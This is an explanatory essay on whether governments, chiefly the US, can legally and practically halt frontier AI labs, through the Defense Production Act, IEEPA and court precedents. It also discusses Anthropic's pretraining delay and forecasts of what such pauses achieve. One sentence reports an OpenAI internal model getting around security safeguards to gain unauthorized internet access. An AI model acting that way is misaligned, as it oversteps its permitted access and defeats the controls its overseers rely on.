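# Whether governments can legally and practically halt their own frontier AI labs

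## What it means to halt a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known American ones, and China has several. A foreign government that fears what such a company is building will usually complain to the company's home government. If China asked the United States to hold back American labs, or the United States asked the same of China, the government receiving the request might agree, refuse, or reply that the labs are private businesses it has no power to stop.

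When a government says it cannot stop its own AI labs, a rival has to decide whether to believe it. If the claim is true, the government may still want a deal and might accept help in making one enforceable. But a government that simply doesn't want to stop its labs has every reason to say the same thing.

Nobody can judge the reply, though, until somebody says what is supposed to stop.

### The activities a government could stop

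A halt is a binding stop to one or more named activities of a lab, with a stated scope and length. The activities that matter most are these:

- New large training runs. A model begins with pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which it learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Stopping pretraining holds up the next generation of models and leaves the present one as it is.
- Smaller-scale research. Between large runs, staff try out new methods on small models and improve finished models with further rounds of training.
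- Internal use of finished models. Labs use their own models to write code and to do research, including research on the models that come next. Customers see none of this.
- Public release. The company sells access through an app, or through an API, a connection by which customers' software sends requests to the lab's computers.
- Transfer of model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture make up the working model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the lab.

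Releasing a model is different from transferring its weights. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that when a company serves a model over an API, the weights never leave its servers. A control on the weights alone would therefore not apply to ordinary users, though it would apply to the lab's own foreign employees. A ban on public release, in turn, does not by itself stop a company from copying the weights to a data center abroad.

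Discussions of halting a lab tend to overlook its internal use of models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which surveys the US government's existing powers, divides the field into hardware, model creation and model dissemination. A model that a lab has finished training and keeps for its own researchers fits badly into that scheme, because it has already been created but not yet disseminated. Yet this internal use may be the activity a rival should worry about most. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control.

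### Anthropic's delay

A recent decision by Anthropic suggests how much of a lab's work can continue when one activity stops. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers and users intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. This was not a halt in the strict sense, because Anthropic imposed the delay on itself and can lift it at will.

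Meanwhile, customers kept their access to the existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Research also continued, but with fewer people, as more than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and related work, in addition to dozens who had moved earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists two further measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, which detect misuse, improve. It also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. The promise does not cover other internal uses.

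Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that delaying pretraining while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low. The two judgments are compatible because Amodei was describing how far the delay sets a company back against its competitors, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous systems arrive. The postponement is probably so short because a lab can keep improving its methods during the delay and use the improvements in the postponed run.

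The 14-day wait looks more useful by the same group's estimates. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

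In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. They say the delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

These estimates deserve some caution. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide distributions. The comparison also puts the pretraining delay at a slight disadvantage, because that delay happens once while the wait recurs with each new model. Still, the ranking seems plausible, and it matters for anyone negotiating a halt, because a government could fully honor a promise to stop all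 large training runs for six weeks and give up almost nothing that its rival cares about.

It can also be hard to tell a real stop from an ordinary gap in the schedule. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be spending the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a sham this public would produce a whistleblower, and perhaps it would. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees, who could presumably check whether the pause is real, but a foreign government couldn't verify it by reading the essay.

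Like Anthropic, OpenAI has held back a training run. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Companies can therefore postpone training when they choose to, but difficulties arise when the government wants a halt and the company does not.

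### Authority, capacity and will

To halt a frontier AI lab, a government needs legal authority, practical capacity and political will. Legal authority is the power under law to order the halt. Practical capacity is the staff, information and physical means to carry it out and detect breaches. Political will is the government's readiness to accept the consequences of using the other two. A government can honestly say it cannot halt a lab only if it lacks authority or capacity. In real cases, each of the three has been missing while the other two were present.

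In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone, which took a few hours. Officials had the will and, in Rozenshtein's view, a plausible legal basis, but there was no practical capacity for the narrow halt they ordered.

*Pacing the Frontier* claims more broadly that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Its signatories who work inside the labs are well placed to know this. But the statement is about holding many labs in several countries to a chosen speed. Stopping a few named activities at a handful of domestic companies should be easier, so the statement does not prove that a government is unable to halt its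 own labs. A government can also choose to build the capacity it lacks.

Will is harder to observe, because governments seldom announce that they lack it. The June order is a fairly clear example. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities, although the same legal route was open. Officials may have thought the other models less dangerous. The Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defense, is a less clear example. Its text lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The Institute for Law & AI found that no administration had used this allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and attributed this to hesitancy and perhaps to doubts about how far the power legitimately extends. Doubt about a power and reluctance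 to use it can be impossible to distinguish from outside. Doubt also makes governments more reluctant to use a power, and courts can't resolve the doubt if nobody uses it.

Company executives also mix the question of whether a pause is possible with whether it is desirable. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The last two bear only on whether a pause is desirable. The first does bear on feasibility, but only that of getting every country to stop. Amodei adds that Anthropic itself would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

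Lifland disagrees with the conclusion. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would resume as slowly as it safely could. The two sides differ over whether Washington should stop American labs and what China would do next, but neither rests its case on Washington being unable to stop them.

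### Where a president's power comes from

The steel seizure of 1952 is the standard American example of a government that had the will and the means to act but not the authority. Justice Hugo Black recounted the events in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union gave notice of a nationwide strike to begin just after midnight on April 9. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defense, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, and the companies obeyed under protest and sued.

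The steel companies won on June 2. Black wrote that the president's power to order the seizure of the mills "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle labor disputes, and had rejected the idea. Two statutes permitted seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One was the Defense Production Act, whose procedure the government's lawyers called too cumbersome for the crisis. Black also rejected the argument that Truman could act as commander in chief, because keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, not the military.

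The same rule about where a president's power comes from applies to halting an AI lab, even though Truman wanted to keep the mills running. Black added that Congress's power to adopt policies like Truman's was "beyond question". A president might therefore truthfully say that he has no authority to stop a lab, even though he and Congress together could create that authority by passing a law, within constitutional limits. A rival government that hears "we have no power" should ask whether "we" means the president alone or includes Congress.

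A district court blocked Truman's seizure on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. Nearly eight weeks passed between Truman's order and the final decision, longer than the six weeks Anthropic announced. An order that courts eventually strike down may still hold for a while if judges leave it in force in the meantime.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that sorts presidential acts by Congress's position on them. According to the passage reprinted by Open Casebook, a president's authority is "at its maximum" when he acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he relies on his own constitutional powers in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain. If he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb".

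An order to stop a training run would be strongest under a statute that plainly covers AI training. If Congress had debated such a power and voted it down, a president who issued the order anyway would be in roughly the same legal position as Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952, a seizure the Supreme Court struck down.

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the government could not build a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing frontier models under existing statutes. It did list older laws, written for other purposes, that might each support part of such a system. A government lawyer who wants to halt a lab without new legislation has to argue that one of these laws can be read to authorize it.

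The major questions doctrine makes it harder to stretch existing statutes to cover AI training. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to reject agencies' claims of power over issues of vast economic and political significance when Congress has not clearly granted that power. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), on limits to greenhouse gas emissions from power plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Major Questions Doctrine* recounts that the majority required the agency to point to "clear congressional authorization" and counted it against the agency that the section it relied on had rarely been used. An attempt to halt AI training under a neglected clause from the 1950s could face the same objection.

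The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine also binds a president in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, six justices ruled against tariffs that the president had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on that point, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), and the law firm Dorsey classes that part of the opinion as non-precedential, so lower courts need not follow it. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result without the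 doctrine. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, partly because of the president's broad authority in foreign policy.

A president who halted labs as part of an understanding with China could make the dissenters' argument, but it would lose if the vote were the same. Much would depend on the size of the order. A year-long stop to every large training run in the country would almost certainly be a question of vast economic significance, while a two-week hold on one model would be much easier to defend as the ordinary use of an existing power. Shorter and narrower halts may therefore be legally safer, but a rival may have less reason to value them.

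In China's one-party system, Communist Party bodies direct the ministries, the legislature and the courts, so no independent court can rule that the leadership lacks authority. If Beijing claimed that it could not halt a lab, it would have to argue mainly that officials do not know enough about the firms or cannot make them comply.

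## Directing production: the Defense Production Act

An American president who wanted to halt a lab without new legislation would probably start with the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Institute for Law & AI ranked it first among existing laws that might support oversight of frontier AI. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, and presidents have since used it mostly to increase the supply of goods, from missiles to baby formula. It is less clear whether a president could use it to stop a company from building something, and courts have had little occasion to decide.

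### What remains of the Act

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says the Act began with seven titles, three of which remain. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of other business and allocate resources. Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date and several other powers, including section 705, on gathering information, and section 708, on voluntary agreements among companies.

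Title III is little help in halting a lab because it pays companies to produce more. In October 2026, for example, the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries. The government could attach safety conditions to such funding, as the Institute suggests, but a lab could avoid them by turning down the money.

### The three powers in Title I

The central provision of Title I is section 4511(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. It gives the president a priorities power, an allocation power, and the power to make companies accept orders.

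Under the priorities power, the president can require companies to perform contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. Agencies rate their orders DO or DX, and a company must put DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before anything unrated. Agencies do this regularly, for software as well as hardware. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this queue-jumping, because a lab would have to serve the Pentagon's requests before those of its other customers but would give it the same product.

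A company might try to refuse a rated order, so the president can also "require acceptance and performance" from anyone he finds capable of doing the work. Lawyers disagree about how far this power goes. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies think they can force companies to accept orders for products the companies don't ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly, and didn't. The Commerce Department's regulation partly supports him, because it lets a company turn down a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the department overrides this. The statute also exempts contracts of employment, so a president could not use this power to force a lab's researchers into government jobs.

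The allocation power has the broadest wording. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities in whatever way he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense, and attach conditions, since he may allocate them "upon such conditions" as he judges fit for that purpose. Baker describes the clause as the kind of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Baker says presidents have barely used it since, though sources disagree somewhat about the exceptions. Rozenshtein says that the Trump and Biden administrations both drew on Title I's broader powers during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits, but the Institute found that the Biden administration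 never invoked the allocation power.

### Gathering information under section 705

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-off surveys of defense-related industries, and last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 put the power to a new use by telling the department to collect regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. The companies had to report their training runs and the security around them, who held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The department had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024.

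*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that the rule exceeded the Act because collecting disclosures has no connection to boosting production, stockpiling or acquiring goods. The Institute found the public arguments against the rule legally dubious, though it conceded that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. No court settled the question before President Donald Trump rescinded the order.

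Section 705 cannot stop a training run, but it could help officials enforce a stop. The text Mehra quotes covers inspection of a company's premises, property and records, so officials enforcing a DPA order could presumably enter a data center and check whether the lab was complying. A rival should therefore be a little skeptical if Washington says it has no means of knowing what American labs are training. Washington had a rule requiring the labs to report this for about a year before giving it up.

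### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to invoke the DPA if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Hegseth had ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Rozenshtein concluded from the available reporting that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which would have been far more coercive than Biden's reporting rule.

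The strength of the Pentagon's position depended on what it was asking for. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open but finds that the breadth of the allocation wording arguably favors the government.

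If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions from the model itself, its legal case would be weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would agree, and compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order. The Pentagon would have a better legal basis than the FBI, which relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that gives no express power to compel production.

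Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want just by having a power available. Having the Defense Production Act available didn't settle this dispute, and the Pentagon went on to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

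An administration that has threatened a lab with the DPA will find it awkward to tell a foreign government that the Act does not cover labs. But Hegseth was demanding that Anthropic provide more, while a halt would require a lab to do less. A halt would therefore avoid the legal questions of whether a product is new and whether a company can be forced to build something against its will. But the government would have to show that its power to direct resources includes a power to withhold them.

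### The argument for a halt order

A government lawyer could build the argument on the allocation power, in four steps:

1. Frontier AI work falls under "national defense" as the Act defines it, so restraining that work can promote the national defense.
2. Computing is something the president may allocate.
3. Allocating no computing to a lab is an allocation.
4. The courts would accept this reading.

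The claim about national defense is fairly strong, because Congress has kept widening the definition. In 1950, it covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure protection after the September 11, 2001, attacks. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used this expanding definition to turn the Act into a general-purpose tool. Presidents also make the necessary findings fairly easily. In June 2026, Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

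A model that could attack power grids or banks would fit the definition well, since critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems. Guidance from the committee that coordinates the use of Title I already lists cyberattacks among the threats Title I can address. Rozenshtein notes that Biden's reporting rule also makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. Mehra objects to using the Act against speculative future dangers, which would count against a halt based on fears about models nobody has built yet. A halt that served only to keep a bargain with China would be even harder to justify, because the president would have to argue that the bargain itself protected the United States in one of the ways the definition lists.

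Treating computing as allocable faces fewer objections, because chips are materials, rented computing is a service, and a data center is a facility. The Institute suggests that the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. Pretraining, smaller-scale research and the internal use of finished models all need computing, so such an order could reach all three. It would do little to stop a company from copying model weights to a data center abroad.

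The argument is weakest where it treats giving a lab nothing as an allocation. To allocate normally means to share out. When the government gave more copper to arms makers during the Korean War, other manufacturers presumably got less, and an order moving a lab's computing to the military or to hospitals would look similar, even if the lab ended up with nothing. If the chips sat idle, the order would look like a ban. A careful lawyer might therefore draft the order to let the lab keep its chips on condition that it started no new pretraining run, relying on the Act's phrase "upon such conditions". That would also make the halt much more precise, because customers could keep using existing models.

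Opponents would say that the Act exists to promote production, not to forbid it, and most of its history supports this view. During the pandemic, officials used the priorities power to speed up the supply of masks, ventilators and vaccines. Gerald Ford used the Act to help build the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Even Trump's pandemic order on meat-processing plants, which Mehra considers beyond the Act's scope, was an order to stay open.

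They could also point to a condition the statute places on control of the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This condition suits a shortage of something the military needs, such as copper, but fits badly if the government has no use for the chips and only wants to keep a lab from using them. Because the condition mentions material but not services or facilities, the government might argue that it doesn't cover rented computing, but a judge could easily find that too clever.

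The best reply is that the Act's wording is broader than its history. The allocation clause doesn't require an allocation to increase anyone's output. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, reads the Act as a wartime law that seems to envisage fairly heavy-handed control of the economy. The Institute also rejected the claim that the Act covers production and not restriction. But it was defending a reporting rule that didn't stop anyone from training models, so its answer is weaker support for using the Act to halt a lab.

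The courts would probably be the largest obstacle. The major questions doctrine would weigh against an order that rested on a clause presidents have rarely used. But Rozenshtein points out that the DPA openly authorizes economic compulsion. He adds that a demand gets harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products, and a halt is very different from such access. A president who used the Act to stop every large training run in the country for a year would probably lose. He would have a better chance with a short restriction on one lab during a cyber emergency, particularly if he could name another use for the computing power. Even then, a judge might suspend the order within days.

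So a president who told Beijing that the DPA gives him no power to halt a lab would be claiming more than anyone knows. He might be able to use it to halt some labs for a short time, and he could find out by trying to use it that way.

### Crowding out a training run

A less direct method is to keep a lab busy. The Institute suggests that the government could order unlicensed companies to prioritize other work over developing dangerous models. For instance, an agency could place a DX-rated order for so much defense work that the lab had no computing power left for pretraining.

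This has the advantage of relying on the priorities power, which agencies use all the time. However, that power lets the government rank one contract against another, and a lab's pretraining run usually isn't done under a customer contract. The lab could fill the government's order and train with its remaining computing power. It could also reject an order for a kind of work it doesn't do, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

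The government might do better to order computing from the cloud company that supplies the lab, because its order would take priority over the lab's rental contract. The Institute mentions a proposal to use the priorities power to secure cloud computing in a crisis, although the aim was to supply the government, not to deprive a lab. This method would be expensive, because the government would have to pay for everything it ordered. The government would also need to use the computing, since a judge who saw the rented chips idle would quickly realize that the order was meant to keep them from the lab. The method would be much less effective against a lab that trains in its parent company's own data centers.

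The Institute thought the government was unlikely to use Title I to license AI development, whether by allocating chips or reordering a lab's work, and described such a use as "unprecedentedly aggressive". Hegseth's threat suggests that officials have since become more willing to use the Act, at least when they want something from a lab.

### An agreed pause under section 708

Section 708 avoids most of these difficulties because it compels nobody. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk an antitrust suit. The section lets the president consult companies about a voluntary agreement that helps provide for the national defense. If he approves the agreement, the companies gain a defense in civil and criminal antitrust cases for whatever they do to carry it out. The Institute's examples include agreements to pause the growth of training runs or set a pace for it.

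An agreement like this would not strictly be a halt, since no lab has to join. It would probably limit labs only as much as the least willing one accepted, because the others would worry about falling behind. But labs might plausibly agree to slow down, given that Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently delayed training on their own initiative. If they were willing and only antitrust law stood in the way, the president could remove that obstacle without a new statute, so the government could not credibly blame antitrust law for failing to arrange a pause.

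### A law close to its expiry date

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. The last long renewal expired on September 30, 2025, and the temporary powers lapsed until a new law in November revived them through January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act then extended them to September 30, 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill, moved that date to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

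As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force but has six days left. Congress will probably pass another stopgap bill. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes Senator Mike Rounds as expecting one that lasts until February or March. That bill could easily include another short extension of the DPA, as the September law did, but this isn't certain.

If the Act lapsed, the president would lose Title I and section 705, and with them any power under the Act to order a halt or demand information. He could still approve a pause that the labs had agreed on, because section 708 is among the few provisions that never expire. When the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush replicated some of its provisions by executive order. But given the steel seizure case, a president could hardly expect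 an executive order without statutory backing to stop an unwilling lab. A rival would also have reason to doubt a promise of a year-long halt that rested on powers Congress was renewing for a few months at a time.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the temporary powers for longer, to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. In June, Representative Warren Davidson offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. If H.R. 7688 does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

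The bill would let the president use Title I powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would only modestly restrict their use for a halt, because he declares national emergencies himself. Davidson (2026), *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also change "necessary or appropriate" to "necessary", so he could no longer issue an order he considered merely appropriate. It would raise a $10,000 fine in Title I to $100,000, which is still very little compared with the cost of a large training run.

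The bill before the U.S. Congress would forbid the president to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market for more than a year. He could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defense required it. Anthropic's six-week delay and a year-long halt would both fit within that limit. If an order withholding chips from labs counted as control of the civilian market, extending it to two years would require another law.

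## Emergency powers over foreign transactions

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, or a court ruled that it didn't authorize a halt, a president might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Presidents mostly use it to impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies and terrorists. It has no expiry date, and it expressly lets a president "prohibit" transactions, so government lawyers wouldn't have to argue, as they would under the Defense Production Act, that the power to allocate includes the power to allocate nothing. But IEEPA covers only dealings in which a foreigner has some interest, and a lab may be able to train a model without any such dealings.

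### The conditions for using IEEPA

To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency, identify a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and act on property or a transaction in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

The president can easily declare a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, he publishes the declaration, sends it to Congress and names the laws he means to use. It expires after a year unless he renews it. The Institute for Law & AI found that IEEPA was the only or main law behind 65 of 71 emergencies declared under the Act. Dozens are still in force, as Chief Justice Roberts noted in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's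 *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congress changed the procedure in 1985, after the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes. To end an emergency, Congress now needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The threat requirement is harder to meet. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", and under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter its source must lie "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". An American lab's model does not obviously qualify. The president could point to foreign hackers who might steal the weights or misuse the model. An emergency over cyberattacks from abroad has existed since 2015, and President Biden relied on it for customer-identification rules for cloud firms. But it would be difficult to identify a foreign source if the fear was that a lab would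 lose control of its own model. The president might instead call Chinese AI development the threat and argue that halting American labs dealt with it because China had agreed to stop too. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review an emergency declaration at all, and Roberts mentioned the claim without ruling on it.

Once he has met these conditions, the president may investigate, regulate, compel, void or prohibit the acquisition, holding, use, transfer, import or export of property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", and transactions involving such property. He may also block these activities during an investigation. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $1 million and, if an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

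"Any interest" can cover a great deal. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, restrictions that stopped most Americans from visiting Cuba as tourists. The restrictions rested on a Treasury rule about property in which Cuba or a Cuban had an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The Treasury had issued the rule under IEEPA's predecessor, which the Court described as granting essentially the same powers. But a hotel bill in Havana plainly involves Cuban property, so the case doesn't settle how small a foreign interest can be and still count.

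### The exemption for information

Congress has exempted some dealings from the president's powers under IEEPA, and the exemption that matters most to AI companies is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress widened in 1994. It stops a president from using these powers to regulate the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whatever the format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, compact disks and news wire feeds. The exemption doesn't cover exports that the government already controls for certain reasons, such as preventing weapons proliferation or terrorism.

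It isn't clear whether the exemption covers AI models, and the Institute regards the transfer of weights overseas as an open question. Weights are information in that they are long lists of numbers, but nobody reads them, and a company uses them more like a machine than a film. A chatbot's answers look much more like a publication. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that a lawsuit filed in June 2026 against the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models has already raised the Berman argument. It considers IEEPA a weaker basis for such an order than the export rules the department used, partly because of this exemption.

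The government might answer that a chatbot's reply doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. According to the encyclopedia entry *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, the Treasury once read the exemption to exclude materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Congress revised the amendment partly in response, so a court might not accept that reading today. Either way, the exemption is about imports and exports, so it would protect foreign sales of a finished model far more than the training of a new one.

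### What Congress took out in 1977

IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, was once used to halt an entire domestic industry. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt cited it to suspend all business at every American bank for four days. The Congressional Research Service considers his authority dubious, because the country was at peace and most of the transactions were domestic. Herbert Hoover's attorney general had warned that such an order would rest on only a "shoe string." Three days after Roosevelt's proclamation, Congress ratified it and extended the Act to peacetime emergencies. The House passed the bill after 38 minutes of debate, working from a draft the Speaker read aloud. A president who lacks authority to halt AI labs may therefore be able to get it very quickly, if Congress shares his alarm.

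By the 1970s, Congress thought it had given the president too much emergency power. The House Committee on International Relations (1977) explained that the new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, would not include authority "to regulate purely domestic transactions or to respond to purely domestic circumstances". The president still has the wider power under the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act, but only during a war that Congress has declared.

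Committee reports are not law, and some judges give them little weight, but the text of IEEPA also requires a foreign interest. A president who used IEEPA to stop a purely domestic training run would be claiming a power that Congress had deliberately withheld. Under Justice Robert Jackson's framework from the steel seizure case, that is when presidential authority is weakest.

### A lab with foreign ties

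Suppose an American lab has a Gulf investment fund as a shareholder, Canadian and Indian researchers, Taiwanese chips in its data center and European customers. Suppose also that the president declares a suitable emergency and uses IEEPA against all of these ties.

- Investors. He could freeze the fund's shares and forbid the lab to take any more of its money. The lab would keep what the fund had already paid in.
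- Staff. He could probably forbid the lab to pay its foreign researchers, because an employment contract gives them a financial interest. Losing them suddenly might slow the lab badly, but their American colleagues could keep a run going.
- Chips. He could block new imports. Chips that the lab has bought and installed are another matter, because a manufacturer doesn't normally keep an interest in a product after selling it.
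- Customers. He could try to ban sales to foreigners, subject to the Berman Amendment. The lab would lose revenue, but it would also get back the computing power that had been serving those customers, and could use it for training.

All this would leave the lab with less money, fewer staff and great difficulty expanding. Its American employees could still continue a training run on chips already installed in the United States. The loss of foreign money might force the lab to stop after many months, but probably not within six weeks.

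The government's best reply would be that a foreign shareholder has an indirect interest in everything the lab owns, including its chips, and that IEEPA lets the president prohibit the "use" of such property. The breadth of the Treasury rule in *Regan v. Wald* gives this argument some support. But most large American companies have some foreign shareholders, so the same argument would let a president close a car factory or a supermarket chain, and Congress's refusal to include domestic transactions would have almost no effect. The lab could also ask its foreign shareholders to sell. If the president blocked the sale to preserve the foreign interest, a judge would probably be unsympathetic.

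The government would have a much stronger case if the foreign interest were in the computing itself. If the Gulf fund owned the chips and rented them to the lab, the president could plausibly forbid the rental. He could also find out who owned the chips, because IEEPA lets him demand contracts and accounts relating to foreign-owned property. Whether a president can use IEEPA to stop a training run may therefore vary from lab to lab.

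IEEPA might be more useful for keeping labs from moving their training abroad during a halt. If some other law stopped training in the United States, a lab could try to rent a data center in Europe or the Gulf. Congress wrote IEEPA to control transactions like paying that data center's foreign owner.

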